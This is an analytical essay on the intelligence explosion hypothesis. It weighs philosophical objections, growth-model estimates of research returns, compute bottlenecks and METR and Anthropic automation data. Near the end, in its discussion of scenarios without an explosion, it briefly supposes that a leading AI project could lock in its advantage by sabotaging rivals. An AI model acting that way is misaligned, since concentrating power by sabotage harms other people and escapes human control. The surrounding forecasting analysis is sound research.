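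Benthall tests whether recalcitrance would rise by considering prediction, which is part of almost every intelligent task. An ideal predictor starts with a probability for each hypothesis and revises it as data arrive. A system could get better at this by calculating more accurately, calculating faster, starting from better probabilities or getting better data. Accuracy has a maximum, and the hardware limits speed. The starting probabilities are by definition not learned from data, so the system has no intelligent way of improving them. Better data have to come from the outside world. Benthall concludes that a system could not achieve an intelligence explosion by rewriting its own software alone, although he grants that his argument against an explosion is not decisive.

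His limits are real, but their existence doesn't show how far away they are. If today's systems are a long way from perfect calculation, a system could improve enormously before reaching that limit. The point about starting probabilities is partly a matter of definition, since engineers who learn from many experiments which designs learn fastest can give the next system a better starting point. An AI company can also buy chips and collect data, so an explosion doesn't have to happen in a system cut off from outside resources.

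### Is the claim extraordinary?

Thorstad gives five reasons for doubting that intelligence would grow as the hypothesis requires. He begins with the principle that extraordinary claims, meaning those that are improbable before we look at the evidence, require extraordinary evidence. One such claim is that intelligence will keep growing exponentially or hyperbolically until it is as far above human intelligence as human intelligence is above that of mice. Its advocates therefore have to do more than show that such growth is physically possible or offer a few suggestive considerations.

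The claim seems extraordinary when described as "intelligence will grow hyperbolically through many orders of magnitude", but not when described as "research will speed up when machines can do it". A possible precedent comes from a model David Roodman published in 2020, in which world economic output has grown faster than exponentially over thousands of years. On that view, an explosion would continue an old pattern. The precedent is not very strong, because the estimates for early periods are rough and world economic growth has not accelerated since the 1960s. It also concerns output, and richer societies are not necessarily more intelligent.

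The subject would still be important if an explosion were unlikely. Chalmers argues that even a 1% chance of one within a century would justify having at least a hundred people think hard about it. Thorstad's principle is about how much to believe, so it doesn't settle how many people should work on the question.

### Research effort against difficulty

Thorstad's next reason is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond without putting the fish back. The fisher catches the easily fooled fish near the surface first, and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, the US regulator approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s it approved fewer than one. Spending on agricultural research in rich countries rose by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields fell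 by 15%.

Computer chips are the example closest to AI. Transistor counts kept doubling between 1971 and 2014, but Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity in the industry fell eighteenfold, so keeping up the pace took eighteen times as much effort. Thorstad does not think AI systems doing research would escape this problem. Productivity falls partly because the body of knowledge grows, and AI systems could cope with that better than people, but the easy discoveries would still be gone.

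The usual reply is that effort can grow faster than difficulty. Thorstad himself notes that several models of explosive growth already include diminishing research productivity. Suppose that AI does all the research, that each doubling of its ability also doubles the research it can do in a year, and that the first doubling takes a year. The speed of later doublings then depends on how much more research each one needs than the one before.

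| Research needed compared with the previous doubling | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | Time for a thousandfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 9 months | 4 weeks | 3.8 years |
| 2 times | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 3 times | 18 months | 38 years | 113 years |

Ideas get harder to find in all three rows, but progress accelerates in the first, stays exponential in the second and slows in the third. So we can't tell which will happen just from knowing that research gets harder. The eighteenfold fall in research productivity was spread over about 21 doublings under Moore's law, so each doubling needed only about 14% more research than the last. If a doubling of transistors also doubled the amount of research being done, each doubling would take a little over half as long as the one before, and progress would accelerate as in the first row. That is a big assumption, because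 more transistors may add much less to research than their number suggests.

Chalmers has a fallback argument in case algorithms stop improving. Speed and numbers alone might produce something close to superintelligence, such as a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses in the Manhattan Project did in five years. Doing five years of work in one second requires a speedup of about 160 million times. A machine that started at human speed and doubled its speed every two years would take about 54 years to get there. Superintelligence may therefore be possible without better algorithms, but something would have to make hardware improve faster than this for it to arrive in an explosion.

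### Bottlenecks and physical limits

A process with many steps can go no faster than its slowest step allows. Thorstad takes this point from Philippe Aghion and colleagues, who apply it to algorithms and economic growth. Suppose nine-tenths of the time it takes to develop a new AI system goes into work that AI can speed up, and the rest into work that it cannot. Making the first part ten times faster makes the whole process about 5.3 times faster, and making it a hundred times faster makes the whole process about 9.2 times faster. However much the first part speeds up, the whole process cannot become more than ten times faster.

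Hardware could plausibly slow an intelligence explosion, because companies have to mine materials, build factories and generate electricity. Thorstad doubts that anyone could make all of these thousands of times more efficient overnight. Software may have less room for improvement than it seems to, because mathematicians and computer scientists have long worked on search algorithms and neural networks.

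This is a good argument against a takeoff in days. It is weaker against an explosion over years, because people and AI systems can work on removing the bottlenecks. If they later found a way to speed up nine-tenths of the remaining work, the ceiling in the example would rise from ten to a hundred. Thorstad first says that a single bottleneck is enough to slow growth, and later that it is enough to halt an explosion. The example supports only the first claim unless the bottleneck is permanent. An explosion driven by better algorithms alone would not have to wait for new factories, though it would still require computers for testing new ideas.

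Thorstad's fourth reason is physical limits, which are permanent. When he wrote, transistors in the best chips were already only about ten times as wide as a typical atom, and packing them more tightly makes them harder to cool. A new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Many forecasters expected Moore's law to end in the 2020s, and most of the others thought it had already ended. Thorstad expects any other route to better AI to run into its own limits.

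Everyone in this debate accepts that there are limits, so the question is how much growth is possible before reaching them. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so human-level intelligence is physically possible on far less power than a data centre uses. Chalmers thinks foreseeable energy supplies would last for many generations of AI+ systems, and that these systems might also find new sources.

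A shortage of energy would not strictly refute Chalmers, since he lists resource limits among the defeaters and concludes only that there will be superintelligence if there are no defeaters. Thorstad attacks the stronger claim that the explosion will happen. Chalmers admits that the line between a defeater and a lack of ability is blurry, because a system without enough resources may never have had the ability to build a successor.

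### What more computing power buys

Thorstad's last reason is that performance rises more slowly than computing power. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, the computing power used had grown exponentially while performance had grown only linearly. If intelligence behaves the same way, exponential growth in intelligence would need computing power to grow much faster than exponentially, and hyperbolic growth would need it to grow faster still. The 33-millionfold rise in transistor counts over fifty years would then not show that machines had become millions of times more intelligent.

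Defenders can answer that some of these straight lines, such as those for chess and Go ratings, come from using a logarithmic scale. Thorstad invites anyone who dislikes his measures to supply others that show consistent exponential growth, and he wrote in 2024 that nobody had offered a plausible one. METR's time horizon, which has grown exponentially for several years, is now a candidate, though it does not measure intelligence in general.

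The scale that matters for an explosion is the amount of useful AI research a system can do. Suppose each doubling of computing power adds the same fixed amount of research per year, so that the annual total goes from 1 to 2 to 3 to 4. Suppose also that each doubling needs 14% more research than the one before, as in the history of chips. At first, each doubling takes less time than the last because annual research grows by more than 14%. By the seventh doubling, annual research is growing by only about 14%, from 7 to 8, so the doublings stop getting shorter. After that, they take longer and longer. In this case, an explosion would begin and then fade after computing power had risen about a hundredfold.

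This shows that Thorstad's second and fifth reasons are stronger together. An explosion could still happen if problems got harder but each improvement greatly increased the research being done, or if returns to computing power were weak but problems stayed equally hard. When problems get harder and returns are weak, as in this example, acceleration ends.

### Turing and Moore's law

Chalmers defends the proportionality thesis with one historical example. The difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was relatively small, but Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance. If small differences in design ability lead to large differences in what people design, a 10% gain in one generation might bring a gain of more than 10% in the next.

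Thorstad objects that the Turing example is a single observation from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas. He grants that proportionality may have held then, but this is little evidence about the fiftieth round of self-improvement. The example also treats intelligence and design ability as the same thing. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and much worse at designing computers, so greater intelligence does not always bring greater design ability. Replacing "intelligence" with "design ability" throughout, as Chalmers's other version of the argument allows, does not fix the example, because it is unclear whether Turing's machines could design anything or whether his advantage as a designer was small.

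Thorstad seems right that the example provides almost no support. Bales and colleagues agree that the thesis needs more evidence but find it less outlandish than it looks. A 10% improvement in one system could give human engineers an idea for a different system that is 10% better at designing AI, though this could take years of trial and error. Chalmers also needs the thesis to hold only for enough steps to reach superintelligence.

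These allowances make the thesis easier to believe, but allowing for delay also weakens it. If each of the 49 generations in the earlier example took three years, superintelligence would arrive after 147 years. The argument from AI+ to AI++ would succeed, but Chalmers's "soon after" would be false, and there would have been no explosion. Bales and colleagues conclude that neither side has made a fully convincing case.

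Bostrom's hyperbolic curve requires recalcitrance to fall in proportion as capacity rises. He supports this by saying that a doubling every 18 months under constant effort roughly matches the record of Moore's law combined with advances in software. Thorstad replies that intelligence did not double every time the number of transistors did, and that effort rose eighteenfold instead of staying constant. He concludes that recalcitrance was rising.

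His point about effort weakens Bostrom's argument less than he suggests. The effort needed for each *doubling* did rise eighteenfold, but Bostrom defines recalcitrance as the effort needed for each additional *unit*. A year's progress added about three million times as many transistors to a chip in 2014 as in 1971, so the effort per added transistor fell by a factor of more than 100,000. If we count transistors as Bostrom's units, accounting for the rise in effort means that recalcitrance fell as about 1/I^0.8 instead of 1/I, and Bostrom's model still gives hyperbolic growth.

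The dispute therefore depends almost entirely on Thorstad's other point, that transistors are the wrong unit. If intelligence rose in a straight line, as chess ratings did, then each unit of intelligence needed eighteen times as much effort by the end. Over the same period, recalcitrance fell steeply if progress is measured in transistors, but rose if it is measured on the linear scale. Bostrom's appeal to Moore's law cannot support his curve until someone explains why transistor count is the right measure of intelligence.

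### If intelligence can only be ranked

There may be no right scale at all. Bales and colleagues point out that the proportionality thesis requires a particular kind of quantity. If C is the capacity to design intelligent systems and I is the intelligence available, then "C is proportional to I" means that

C = aI

for some positive constant a. The equation makes sense only if we can multiply an amount of intelligence by a number. It may be that we can only put levels of intelligence in order, in which case one system can be more intelligent than another but never 10% or twice as intelligent.

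The Mohs scale of mineral hardness only ranks minerals. Topaz is 8 and diamond is 10 because diamond scratches topaz, but it doesn't follow that diamond is 25% harder. The numbers could just as well be 8 and 50. If intelligence can only be ranked too, the proportionality thesis is neither true nor false, because "proportionate" has no meaning. The objection also affects critics of the thesis who appeal to diminishing returns, since we could not say that one gain in intelligence was smaller than the last.

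If we could only rank systems by intelligence, we could still say that each can build one more intelligent than itself. But that does not guarantee superintelligence, because a sequence of increasingly intelligent systems could stay below some level forever. Chalmers rules this out by requiring each increase in intelligence to be at least δ, which needs more than a ranking.

One response is to construct a better measure. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) suggest that future work might define intelligence as the power to achieve goals across a standard range of environments, with a penalty for using more resources. Someone would still have to choose the environments and how to weight them, and a different choice could change the size of every gain. Bales and colleagues read Bostrom charitably, as assuming only as much structure as his equations need to make useful predictions, but they leave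 open what that structure is.

Another way is to measure research instead of intelligence. We can meaningfully talk about doubling or halving the number of researcher-years people would need to do the AI's work, or the time between one fixed improvement and the next. We can therefore argue about whether research would accelerate by these measures even if intelligence can only be ranked. Concluding that this would lead to superintelligence takes a further argument, because a million researcher-years of AI work a year might come from a very large number of systems, none of them much more able than a good human researcher.

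### Starting and lasting

Thorstad says that sceptics deny that proportionality will keep holding through a long process of self-improvement, though they don't deny that it held at some point in the history of AI. But some of his reasons for scepticism could also keep acceleration from starting once AI takes over the research.

| Reason for doubt | Could it prevent acceleration from starting? | Could it end acceleration later? |
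|---|---|---|
| Ideas get harder to find | Yes, if difficulty grows faster than effort from the outset | Yes, if difficulty overtakes effort |
| Bottlenecks | Yes, if one already sets the pace of research | Yes, as other steps speed up and one is left behind |
| Physical limits | Only if AI is already close to them | Yes, at some point |
| Performance lags behind computing power | Yes, if extra computing power adds too little research | Yes, as each doubling adds proportionally less |

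Two objections do not belong in the table because neither describes a mechanism that would slow anything down. The demand for extraordinary evidence concerns how confident we should be, and the ranking objection questions what "acceleration" means when the quantity is intelligence.

In Benthall's model, rising recalcitrance can also prevent an explosion from starting, while the limits he describes on accuracy and speed can only end one. An explosion would not start if people were unable to build anything more intelligent than themselves, which is one of the obstacles Chalmers lists. He thinks this unlikely, and most of his critics focus on other objections.

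The singularity hypothesis can be true even if a limit eventually stops the explosion, as long as the explosion lasts long enough. In the first row of the earlier table, each doubling of ability needs 1.5 times as much research as the last, and ten doublings take less than four years and raise ability a thousandfold. A limit that took effect only after those ten doublings would not make the hypothesis false. But if the limit took effect after two, AI would be only about four times as capable as when it took over the research.

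*Rebooting the Singularity*, by Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson, separates a weak version of the singularity hypothesis from a strong one. It argues that the weak version is easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. If this is right, an objection that defeats only the strong version removes much less of the danger than it seems to.

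## When research by AI would speed itself up

Research by AI systems would accelerate if each improvement in their software enabled more additional research than the next improvement required. Economists have an equation that reduces this condition to a single number, and several researchers have tried to estimate that number from the history of software. Their estimates fall on both sides of the threshold for acceleration.

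### The growth model

The economist Charles Jones published the equation in 1995 to describe how research raises productivity. For AI software, it becomes

dA/dt = δ·A^(1−β)·R^λ

Here A is the level of the software, R is the research effort spent on it, and δ is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the percentage gain from a given amount of research halves every time A doubles. The exponent λ measures how much progress extra effort adds. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the progress made in a year, and if it is lower, progress less than doubles because some of their work overlaps.

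With a fixed number of human researchers, the percentage growth rate falls as the software improves. Steady growth needs ever more research, as it did in the chip industry. But AI researchers are themselves software. If A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many of them, so R rises in step with A. Putting A in place of R and combining the constants gives

dA/dt = k·A^(1+λ−β)

The percentage growth rate is now k·A^(λ−β), which rises over time only if λ is larger than β. Economists usually write this condition in terms of the ratio r = λ/β, which they call the returns to research effort. When software and research effort are both growing steadily, the software doubles r times for each doubling of effort. Progress slows down if r is below 1 and accelerates if r is above 1, because doubling research effort then more than doubles the software, which in turn more than doubles the research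 effort.

Ord's equation, dA/dt = kA^r, has the same form, but his r is the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. This usually differs from λ/β, though one exceeds 1 exactly when the other does. From here on, r means λ/β.

Suppose that β is 1 and the first doubling takes six months.

| λ (and r) | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 5.2 months | 1.7 months | 35 months |
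| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 60 months |
| 0.7 | 7.4 months | 39 months | 15 years |

A fairly small change in λ therefore determines whether ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold rise, take three years or fifteen. Most economists would object to the first row, because a λ above 1 means researchers help one another more than they get in one another's way. But once the length of the first doubling is fixed, the timing depends only on the difference between λ and β, so a λ of 0.8 and a β of 0.6 would give the same times.

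The length of the first doubling matters as much as r. Forethought estimates that fully automated research would immediately make software progress 2 to 32 times faster than it was from 2020 to 2024, with a median of 8. Much of this is guesswork, and one critic complained that half the inputs to one of the estimates came from asking five lab employees. If the median is right and software had been doubling every eight months, the next doubling would take one month. Even with λ at 0.7 and β at 1, ten doublings would take about two and a half years, and the tenth would take six and a half months, still less than the eight months before automation. Progress would slow after the initial jump, so this would not count as an explosion, but the software would still improve a thousandfold.

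The equation also treats progress as continuous, while real AI systems arrive in generations. In the first row of the table, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 46 months. If improvements came only every three months, each depending on the level reached in the previous round, the same equation would give a rise of about 800-fold in those 46 months, and a thousandfold rise would take 48 months instead of 35.

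In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord proves that capability becomes infinite at a finite date only if the lengths of the rounds add up to a finite total and the gains add up to infinity. Even shrinking gains of 1, ½, ⅓ and so on would be enough if the rounds shortened quickly enough. He would like AI companies to report how long their rounds take, because doubling times alone can't show whether these conditions are met. Doubling times can shrink towards zero while the rounds stay the same length.

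### More copies of the same researcher

In this model, A stands for efficiency, the amount of useful work that software gets out of a given amount of computing power. After A doubles ten times, the same chips could run a thousand times as many AI researchers, but each would be only about as able as the first. Ord therefore says that the model describes a labour explosion and does not model an intelligence explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since the AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent. That seems reasonable, but the equation can't be used to estimate how much more intelligent the successors would be.

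The model also holds only if a thousand copies of an AI system do a thousand times as much research as one, apart from the losses that λ covers. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson assume in *Rebooting the Singularity* that the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to efficiency and computing power. A critic of their draft objected that copies of one system have the same ideas and blind spots, so a second copy adds less than a second person would.

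Kirk-Giannini answered with a thought experiment about Ava, a talented engineer whom a machine can duplicate. Her copies could retrain and develop ideas of their own, whereas a company that keeps hiring people must eventually settle for weaker candidates. The critic accepted that a few copies of Ava would increase output roughly in proportion to their number, but expected a large company staffed only by Avas to suffer from groupthink. In the equation, λ would then be lower for copies than for people. The estimates of r come almost entirely from research by people, so we can't use them to check whether the critic is right.

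### Estimates of r

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) show in *Estimating Idea Production* how inaccurate this can be. Their best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers record its progress in detail. They used its ratings from 2013 to 2024 to work out how much less computing power each version needed to play equally well. They measured effort by the number of tests the project ran each day.

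Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and its testing by 23%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 2.4, but fitting the whole equation gives 0.83, on the other side of the threshold. Division works best once growth is steady, and Stockfish's apparently was not yet. If r is 0.83, a 23% yearly rise in testing can sustain only about 19% yearly growth in efficiency, so the 55% would not have lasted.

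The chess result has a standard error of 0.15, so it is not significantly below 1. The fitted values of λ and β, 0.39 and 0.48, also imply a very gradual slowdown. If AI software followed the same pattern and its first doubling took six months, ten doublings would take about 79 months, compared with 60 at a steady pace. An observer might need years to notice that progress was slowing.

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* points out that records this detailed are rare in software. For each of four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only one overall growth rate, and they measured effort by counting authors on published papers.

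| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Median r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers (programs that test whether a logical formula can be true) | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming (a standard method of optimisation) | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

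All four medians are above 1, but only the interval for SAT solvers lies entirely above it, and that result rests on weak evidence. Erdil and colleagues derived the two-year doubling time for SAT solvers by combining the usual two-year doubling under Moore's law with a sentence in another paper's summary, according to which algorithms contributed at least as much to progress as hardware did. They warn that their results for all four fields depend on the choice of input, and that a single data point is not enough to tell whether the equation fits at all.

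They also reanalysed the data that Nicholas Bloom and colleagues used to argue that ideas are getting harder to find across the American economy. They estimated r at about 0.25, but could not rule out that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity. The two series rose together so closely that 67 years of data were about as useful as three years' worth for separating λ from β. Thorstad's figures for research productivity in the chip industry come from the same study, and Erdil and colleagues think a similar criticism applies to its other cases. This evidence is therefore weaker than it looks, although ideas may well be getting harder to find.

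In the empirical half of their paper, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson use the software estimates to argue that strong growth in machine learning is plausible. A reader found that their draft mixed results from simple division with results from the full model. Kirk-Giannini explained that they had intended to use simple division, which he considers less vulnerable to mistakes in the choice of model. Division gives a higher r in all four fields, raising the estimate for linear programming from 1.08 to 1.51. Erdil and colleagues recommend against division because it depends on the same underlying equation and adds problems of its own, and the Stockfish result supports their view.

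In *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill give a central estimate of 1.89 for language models, which matter most here, with a range from 1.07 to 3.21. They think the results make an explosion hard to rule out, but that the data on both research effort and progress are very imperfect. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls the picture mixed but accepts that returns could be high enough for hyperbolic growth. Forethought's estimate of a 60% chance of acceleration reflects the same uncertainty, with a central r of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

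One error probably inflates many of these estimates. Machine learning researchers test their ideas on computers, and the computing power available to them has grown enormously. An estimate that counts only people credits them with progress that partly came from more and larger experiments. This would matter less if hardware kept growing at the same pace during an explosion, but a software intelligence explosion would happen without that growth.

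### Whether computing power would hold research back

Thorstad's point about bottlenecks applies here, because even with millions of AI researchers, progress could depend on how many experiments the available chips could run. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily computing power and labour can replace each other. If the price of labour rises by 1% relative to that of computing power, companies will use σ% more computing power per worker. A σ of zero means that the two are useful only in fixed proportions.

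Suppose that labour and computing power both start at 1 and are weighted equally, and that labour then rises a thousandfold while computing power stays the same. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between them, is 2, research effort rises about 266-fold. If σ is ½, research effort almost doubles, and no amount of extra labour can raise it above 2.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what this means for growth once AI can fully replace human researchers. If σ is above 1, an explosion requires r to be above 1, as usual. If σ is exactly 1, λ multiplied by labour's share of research must exceed β. This condition is stricter because only part of research effort rises with the number of AI researchers. If σ is below 1, research effort reaches a ceiling, and progress can accelerate only if ideas get easier to find as software improves.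 Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then have caused an explosion without AI's help.

They estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to staff during this time, and the laboratories used far more of it per employee. In the first version of the analysis, the estimate is 2.58, which implies that labour can replace computing power fairly easily and a bottleneck is unlikely.

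In the second version, Whitfill and Wu change an input to the number of experiments near the size of a leading model that a laboratory could afford, because realistic experiments need more computing power as the leading models grow. The price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. With this input, the estimate of σ falls to −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is near zero, extra researchers would be nearly useless without extra experiments, and progress with fixed hardware could not accelerate.

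The data are too weak to decide between the two versions. There are only 27 observations, one for each laboratory in each year, and the staff numbers include people who do no research. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research computing. Based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024, they assumed that every laboratory used a third as much computing power for research as for training in every year. This assumption makes the number of large experiments constant, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

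The first estimate also depends on how the price of computing power is calculated. The paper describes its robustness checks as qualitatively similar, but a different price calculation lowers σ from 2.58 to 0.89. This is slightly below the threshold of 1, though the difference is within the margin of error. So even the more optimistic estimate does not consistently favour an explosion.

How much the supply of chips limits AI research depends largely on whether small experiments can predict the results of large ones. If researchers can test an idea at a thousandth of full size and trust the result, the same chips allow a thousand times as many useful tests. A constant advantage of this kind would not change Whitfill and Wu's conditions. But AI researchers might keep getting better at designing and interpreting small tests, and chips would then limit research less as the software improved.

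### Efficiency and capability

Another weakness of the basic model is that it treats a large enough group of weak researchers as equal to one excellent researcher (Tadepalli 2026, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*). It implies, for example, that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and instead models research as many tasks, only some of which AI can do.

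AI can then improve in capability, the share of research tasks it can perform at all, and in efficiency, the amount of work it does per unit of computing power on those tasks. Doing a task better counts as efficiency, because the model treats higher quality as equivalent to using less computing power. Since all the tasks are needed and their outputs cannot easily replace one another, neither kind of improvement can make up for a lack of the other. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, a fixed amount of computing power has to cover more tasks, and the total supply of AI labour does not grow.

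Each side has its own version of r, and a software intelligence explosion requires both to be above 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli divides the logarithm of yearly efficiency growth (about 2.5-fold, or 0.92 in logarithms) by the logarithm of yearly growth in research staff at AI laboratories (about 2.4-fold, or 0.86). The result is 1.07, barely above the threshold, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

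Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system completes half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person needs. He assumes a system can do every task up to that length and none beyond it. He estimates how work is spread across short and long tasks from the 96 tasks in METR's test that have measured human times. By this estimate, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. He excludes the growth in the horizon that came from extra computing power and gets 3.45 for capability, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

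To combine the uncertainties, Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of values from the plausible range of each input. Capability grew fast enough in 85% of the sets and efficiency in 56%, but both in only 49%. He warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose to cover the published evidence. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the sets, which is a more robust result.

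Whether the threshold is met therefore depends mainly on how fast efficiency is improving, and estimates of that rate differ by a factor of more than ten. One study, based on falling prices for running open models, implies a rate that gives an r of about 1.4 when divided by Tadepalli's figure for staff growth. Another found that training efficiency improved 6,930-fold between 2012 and 2023, with 2,700-fold of that coming from changes whose benefit depends on the scale of computing. The remaining 2.6-fold gain over eleven years would make r about 0.1. This lower figure matters for arguments that assume fixed hardware, because gains that grow with scale may be much smaller when the scale stops growing.

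The model leaves out computing power for experiments, so Whitfill and Wu's bottleneck could prevent an explosion even if both of the model's conditions held. It also leaves out some ways an explosion could be more likely. In the model, some share of the tasks always needs people, so it does not cover full automation. If AI became better than the best humans at choosing research directions, that would appear in the model only as an efficiency gain on one task.

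According to Tadepalli, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Cunningham and colleagues, also separates capability from efficiency, but it concentrates on measuring how strongly one quantity responds to another and does not derive those responses from a model of individual tasks. In an earlier model, Cunningham and Manish Shetty compare AI research to picking apples, where AI can reach only up to a certain height. They assume that AI labour is abundant, so efficiency does not limit progress as it does in Tadepalli's account.

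### Measured progress in AI

METR's time horizon is also the most direct reply to Thorstad's claim that nobody had offered a plausible performance measure with consistent exponential growth. According to the figures Tadepalli uses, it doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, or every 131 days since 2023. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, although a correction two months later lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

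This is exponential growth in what AI systems can do, so Thorstad can no longer say that every available measure of performance lags far behind. It is weaker evidence for an explosion, because companies were also spending much more on computing power during these years. Software accounts for only 46% of the growth in the estimate Tadepalli relies on. With software progress alone, a doubling that took 131 days would have taken about 285.

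The shorter doubling times since 2023 could be an early sign of recursive self-improvement, but other causes probably explain most of the change. Research staff and computing power were also growing fast, and AI did only a small part of the research for most of this period. To detect the feedback loop, researchers would have to show that progress was speeding up by more than the extra people and chips could explain.

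The measure's tasks are mostly software and research work that people can do at a computer, and Ord notes that METR does not think its current test can measure horizons beyond 16 hours. The shape of the curve also depends on the scale, as it does with chess ratings, so Thorstad could accept the data and still ask why doubling the length of a task should count as doubling intelligence.

AI companies publish more direct evidence about research by AI, but it comes from their own measurements. Whitfill and Wu cite Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a real but very small case of AI improving AI. In 2025, the system found improvements to algorithms and cut the training time of language models by 1%. Since then, companies have reported internal speed-ups from using AI, but each uses different statistics, and Tadepalli thinks it is unclear whether these statistics are the ones that matter for an explosion.

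Anthropic has published one of the more detailed estimates of how much AI research is automated. It divided its research and development on AI models into 378 task categories, weighted them by staff time, and rated how far AI had automated each one. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it reported that its Claude models "led" 26% of the work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings and has not published the task list or the individual scores, so nobody outside the company can check the result.

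If the figures are right, the share of work that people led fell by about a quarter in six months. At the rate Tadepalli derives from METR's tasks, with the growth in computing power included, the share that only people can do would fall much faster, by about 72% in the same time. The comparison is rough, because a system may be able to do a task that a company does not yet let it lead, and his formula holds only for tasks above a certain length. But the difference suggests that automation inside a laboratory may be slower than the time horizon implies, in which case capability could be a tighter limit than he found.

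His model also shows why automating a large share of the work may have little effect at first. With his central value for how easily one task's output can replace another's, automating 26% of the work could raise research output at most 2.2-fold, even with unlimited computing power. Automating 90% would raise that limit to about 370-fold. Most of the possible gain comes from the last part of the work to be automated, so a modest speed-up today is poor evidence about what would happen once AI did nearly all of it.

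## What follows if the hypothesis is false

The evidence on returns to research leaves a serious chance that AI will never cause an intelligence explosion. In the argument for loss of control, the explosion is the reason to expect a large gap between AI and people, change too fast for people to react to, power concentrated in one project, and an urgent need to act. How many of these expectations would still be justified without an explosion depends on what happens instead. For example, AI might surpass human intelligence without runaway growth. The computer scientist Toby Walsh thinks a singularity is unlikely. According to *The Singularity May Be Near* (Yampolskiy, 2017), he doubts that AI will lead to runaway growth but does not argue that it will fail to surpass human intelligence. Yampolskiy largely agrees, though he thinks a singularity is more likely than Walsh does.

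### Four ways to fail

The table shows what the growth of AI would still contribute to the argument in four cases without an explosion.

| What happens instead | A large gap? | Too fast to react to? | Power in one project? | Urgency? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth stays steady | Yes, in time | Only if the rate is high | No | Only if the start is near |
| Growth accelerates, then levels off above human level | Smaller, perhaps large enough | Yes, for a while | Only until rivals catch up | Yes, if the start is near |
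| Growth levels off near human level | Not for any single system | Not beyond that level | No | Less |
| AI never does research well | Only through human research | Probably not | No | Little |

Steady growth covers a wide range of outcomes. As *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains, effective compute (computing power adjusted for better software) could keep growing exponentially while AI capabilities grow exponentially, linearly or at some rate in between. If capability doubles every year, a system that starts at human level will reach about a thousand times human level after ten years. If it instead gains one human level's worth of capability every year, the same rise takes almost a thousand years. Chalmers might count the yearly doubling as an explosion, since his version requires only exponential growth.

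Exponential or linear growth in capability doesn't explain why one project would dominate. If capability doubles every year, a project with a one-year lead is always twice as capable as its rival. If capability rises by the same amount every year, that lead makes the project twice as capable at first but only 10% more capable after ten years. In an explosion, the ratio between the two projects' capabilities keeps growing even if the lead in time stays the same.

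*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a gradual view in which diminishing returns or bottlenecks might delay superintelligence until a decade or more after AI can fully automate research. Critics reply that this view underestimates how much AI would accelerate research.

Capability growth could also accelerate and then stop above human level. Suppose a system's capability doubles in a year, then in six months, then in three months, then in six weeks, and then stops growing at sixteen times its starting level. That is well below the hundredfold or thousandfold increases that advocates of the hypothesis usually have in mind, but the last two doublings take only four and a half months, so people would have little time to react.

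Concentration would be temporary in this case. When the leading project reaches the ceiling, a rival three months behind on the same curve is at a third of its level. Three months later they are equal, if the same obstacle stops them both. The leader would therefore have only a few months to make its advantage permanent, for example by sabotaging the rival. Whether it could do so depends on what a system can do at sixteen times the starting level, which we can't infer from the growth curve.

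Nobody knows where such a ceiling would be. *From AGI to ASI* notes that friction and limits tend to end rapid growth in finite natural systems, and that AI has only just begun to automate AI research. It recommends tracking possible obstacles and how much research AI is doing. This is harder because, as Tadepalli points out, researchers have no common way to measure the automation of AI research.

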